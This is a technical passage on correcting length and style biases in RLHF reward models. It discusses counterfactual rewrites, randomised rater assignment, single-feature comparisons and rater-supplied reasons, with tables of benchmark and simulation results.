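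The retrained reward model no longer favoured longer answers. Kim and colleagues tested it on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had chosen a much shorter answer. The original model agreed with 24.9% of these votes, and the retrained one with 49.3%. Random guessing would agree with about half of them, so this does not show that the retrained model had learned to recognise better content. Its average accuracy on RewardBench was 50.6%, also close to chance.

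The policies nevertheless improved. Kim and colleagues compared their answers with those of Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval:

| Reward model used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.97% | 28.45% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 12.19% | 11.34% | 1,026 |
| Retrained on rewritten pairs | 37.18% | 32.55% | 1,118 |

ODIN's policy wrote similarly short answers but won far less often, so brevity alone does not explain the gain. The retrained reward model must have guided the policy in some useful way that its benchmark scores do not reflect.

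### When a rewrite changes too much

The rewriting step can mix content with style. In Crome, the language model may list conciseness as a content attribute, although the graph treats length as spurious. In the global warming example, the conciseness upgrade trains the reward model to prefer a shorter answer, while the accuracy upgrade trains it to prefer a longer one. The overall effect on length then depends on which attributes the language model chooses. In the 2026 version of the paper, Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that these attributes are only the language model's proxies for the true causes of quality.

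The rewriting model also has its own style, which matters if its text appears more often on one side of the comparison. In Kim and colleagues' pairs where GPT-4o-mini's version has equal length but worse content, that version always loses. These pairs make up about 52% of the training set, and a reward model could rank them correctly by detecting GPT-4o-mini's phrasing, without using the content.

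Crome is better protected because it labels its upgrades as preferred and its downgrades as rejected, so Gemini's phrasing appears in both preferred and rejected responses. Filtering must preserve this balance, however. If the filter left three upgrades for every downgrade, a reward model could get 75% of these pairs right by always choosing Gemini's version.

Developers could also pass both answers through the same rewriting model, as in RATE's double rewrites. Both answers would then contain the changes that model tends to make, but each pair would take more computation to produce.

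Automatic checks may miss such problems. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to test whether each rewrite had kept or changed the meaning as intended, and it rejected fewer than 1% of about 945,000 pairs. Either nearly all the rewrites succeeded or the classifier accepted too many failed ones. Having people judge a random sample would help settle this, and would also show whether they agree with the labels the method assigns.

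### Collecting labels by design

Developers could also intervene in how they collect human labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard randomly assigning prompts and answers to a representative group of raters as the gold standard. This lets developers estimate how people would judge prompts they would not have written themselves, but it does not remove any taste for style that the raters share.

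Randomising only some of the prompts may be enough. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this with the helpfulness and harmlessness labellers from the earlier example, using synthetic labels for the judgments missing from the original dataset. The table gives the accuracy of their adversarial reward model.

| Share of labels on the other group's type of prompt | Accuracy on own type | Accuracy on the other type |
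|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.4% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 50% (fully random) | 66.3% | 63.7% |

Swapping a tenth of the prompts brought more than half of the possible gain on the other type, without reducing accuracy on the labellers' own type. However, it requires paying raters to judge questions they did not ask and may not understand, whereas chatbot users rate answers to their own questions for free.

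Another proposal is to show raters two answers that differ in a single feature. If the rest of the text stays the same, their choices identify the controlled direct effect of that feature, including any taste for polish. The developer can then decide whether to reward that feature. This requires a language model that can reliably vary one feature at a time, and the number of comparisons grows quickly. With five yes-or-no features, each prompt has 80 possible pairs that differ in exactly one. To reduce the work, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters only about the pairs that would be most informative for the reward model.

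They also recommend asking raters for reasons. Hwang and colleagues tested this in robot learning with a method called ReCouPLe. A language model converts the reason, such as the larger size of the cube in the earlier example, into a direction ψ in the space where the reward model represents the robot's movements. The method then splits the representation φ of each movement into a part along that direction and a remainder:

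φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Each part contributes to the reward. Training requires the part along the reason to predict the preference, and penalises the model when the remainder contributes different amounts to the two movements' rewards. If colour falls in the remainder, the reward model can no longer use it to explain the preference for the larger cube.

Hwang and colleagues trained on two tasks in which the larger cube had opposite colours, then swapped the colours. Accuracy on the picking-up task was 60.0% without raters' reasons and 82.0% with them. It was 78.3% when only a quarter of the pairs had a reason, so raters may not need to explain every choice.

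The penalty on the remainder assumes that the two movements differ little except in the stated reason. A looser version requires only that the reason matter more than everything else. In a test with several possible reasons and a misleading background colour, the looser version reached 79.3% on a pushing task, compared with 71.3% for the strict version and 23.3% for a standard reward model. The looser version also seems better suited to comparisons of written answers, where people can have many reasons for their choice.

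A program generated all the reasons in these simulations, and each named something the true reward depended on. People may be less reliable. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the errors in confidently worded answers, so a rater might choose such an answer and sincerely explain that it was more accurate. The reason would then train the reward model to favour accuracy, while the label would train it to favour confidence. Other reasons would be honest but ambiguous. A rater who called an answer "easier to follow" could mean its argument or its bullet points.
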